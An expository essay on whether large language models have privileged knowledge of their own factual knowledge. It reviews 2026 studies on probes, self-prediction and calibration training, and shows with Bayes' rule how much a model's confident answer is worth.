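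A model could have self-knowledge without second-order computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the mechanism for recognising known names seems to operate separately from the one that retrieves facts about them. The recognition mechanism could give a model useful information about what it knows without inspecting the retrieval. For a user deciding whether to trust an answer, privileged access matters more than second-order computation.

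### The case for limited self-knowledge

Comparisons between models can also hide self-knowledge, because models tend to know the same things. A signal that shows whether Llama knows an answer will often predict whether Gemma does. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three models of similar size in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Across all the questions, probes trained on a model's own internal state generally predicted its success no better than probes trained on another model's.

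The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. Here the model's own state was the better predictor for all three models on all three sets of factual questions. They expressed the advantage as a share of the possible improvement:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) ÷ (1 − best outside AUROC)

The advantage on factual questions was typically about 5%, and it did not appear in mathematics. This difference makes sense because one can see how difficult a calculation is from the problem, but can't tell from a question whether a particular model has stored the fact. The advantage also appeared only after about the first quarter of a model's layers and then grew, as one would expect if it came from retrieving the fact.

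This is the best evidence for privileged access to factual knowledge, but the signal is weak. In one version of the test, the published figures imply that Gemma 2 9B's own state predicted its success on contested trivia questions with an AUROC of about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the best outside model. The method also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. Gemma is wrong on these questions whenever the other model is right, so any sign that the other model knows the answer is misleading. Such a sign would itself be specific to one model, so the result still supports self-knowledge, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

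*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports another kind of advantage, found by using models' explanations of their answers to predict how the models would behave on related questions. A model's own explanation improved these predictions more than an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar finding by Binder and colleagues. A model they trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on the same behaviour. Song and colleagues compared models with near-twins, but neither of these studies did, so the advantage could come from similarity alone.

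Results on behaviour are also mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The models were shown the exact test questions, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, so asking about the model itself added nothing.

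One of the nine tests measured how accurate the models were on different academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a model, because the models mostly did badly on the same subjects. A model could therefore predict its accuracy by subject quite well from general knowledge about AI, and even perfect self-knowledge would hardly improve the prediction. Self-knowledge is better tested within a subject, where one model may have stored a word that another has not.

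### Training models to report what they know

A model might have information about its own knowledge but not use it when someone asks what it knows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to use this information. They used each trivia question in two separate conversations, asking for the answer in one and only whether the model knew it in the other.

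The method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, scores each copy, and moves the model toward the copies that did best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and another for correctly judging, with a "yes" or "no", whether its answer was right. Without the point for right answers, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything wrong and always saying "no".

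To keep a general tendency to say "yes" from inflating the result, Park and colleagues used a measure from psychology called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of right answers with a "yes") − *z*(share of wrong answers with a "yes")

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means "yes" carries no information, and a *d′* of 1 is moderately good. The table gives results for two commercial models and a small open model before and after the training. The "yes" rates follow from the researchers' published figures.

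| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B after training | 42% | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |

Gemini's "yes" or "no" matched the outcome 91% of the time, more often than any other model's, but mainly because it nearly always said "yes" and its answers were usually correct. Training made the small model much less likely to claim knowledge it lacked but hardly changed its accuracy. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 reached an AUROC of about 0.75 after the same training.

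The improvement could still come from learning which trivia questions are hard. Park and colleagues tested whether the small model relied on familiar wording by teaching it the answers to half the questions in a set about fictional events. They then gave it the usual training on real trivia and asked whether it knew the answers to the questions about fictional events. Its *d′* was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without the trivia training.

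Because the events were invented, familiarity from the model's original training can't explain this result, but familiarity from the lessons still could. The model got about half of the fictional questions right, presumably mostly the ones it had studied, so it could have told which answers it knew just by recognising questions it had seen before. A stricter test would show the model every question equally often but give it the answers to only half.

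*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests another reason a model's reports may understate its knowledge. As the researchers trained models to make decisions, the accuracy of the models' reports about those decisions lagged far behind their decision-making, then improved suddenly. A test given early in training could therefore miss an ability that appears later.

### How to read one confident answer

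Someone with a single answer can't run these tests, but Bayes' rule shows how much an assured answer should count:

P(right | assured) = P(right) × P(assured | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(assured | right) + P(wrong) × P(assured | wrong)]

P(right) is the model's accuracy on questions of that kind. P(assured | right) is the share of its right answers that it gives with assurance, and P(assured | wrong) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. "Assured" can mean meeting any fixed standard, such as a stated confidence of at least 90%.

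Suppose a model is right about Klingon grammar 80% of the time, and is confident in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it is confident in 68, of which 64 are right and 4 are wrong. Its confident answers are therefore right 94% of the time.

Suppose the model is right about Klingon vocabulary only 30% of the time, and sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 24 are confident and right and 42 are confident and wrong, so a confident answer is right only 36% of the time (24 out of 66). A confident answer on a subject the model knows well may sound identical, but it is almost certainly right.

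Two things changed between these cases, and the next table separates their effects. Each cell gives the chance that an assured answer is right.

| Accuracy on the subject | Assured in 20% of wrong answers | Assured in 60% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 84% |
| 30% | 63% | 36% |

A model's claim to know an answer can be weak evidence that the answer is right. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of Park and colleagues' trivia questions, and on 88% of those it said it knew. Its claim to know therefore raised the chance of a right answer by less than three percentage points. When it said it didn't know, it was still right 54% of the time.

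A user can estimate these numbers by asking the model for, say, 50 words chosen at random from a published Klingon dictionary. The test questions have to be the same kind the user wants to ask, because the model's record on Klingon grammar or Spanish vocabulary is a poor guide to how it will do on Klingon nouns. Similarly, a confidence threshold set in English let through twice as many errors in Tamil.

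Asking a model the same question again provides less evidence than it seems to. A model that has invented a word for "spoon" may give that word with the same confidence every time, so counting each repetition as new evidence would make the word seem more likely to be correct than it is. A dictionary entry is better evidence because its errors are unlikely to match the model's.

A model may be less confident in its wrong answers because it has self-knowledge or because it recognises hard questions. The difference doesn't matter for this purpose, but it does when the model is used on a subject where nobody has checked it. Cues that work on one subject may fail on the next, as they did when the score of Seo and colleagues' question-only predictor fell from 0.826 to 0.576.
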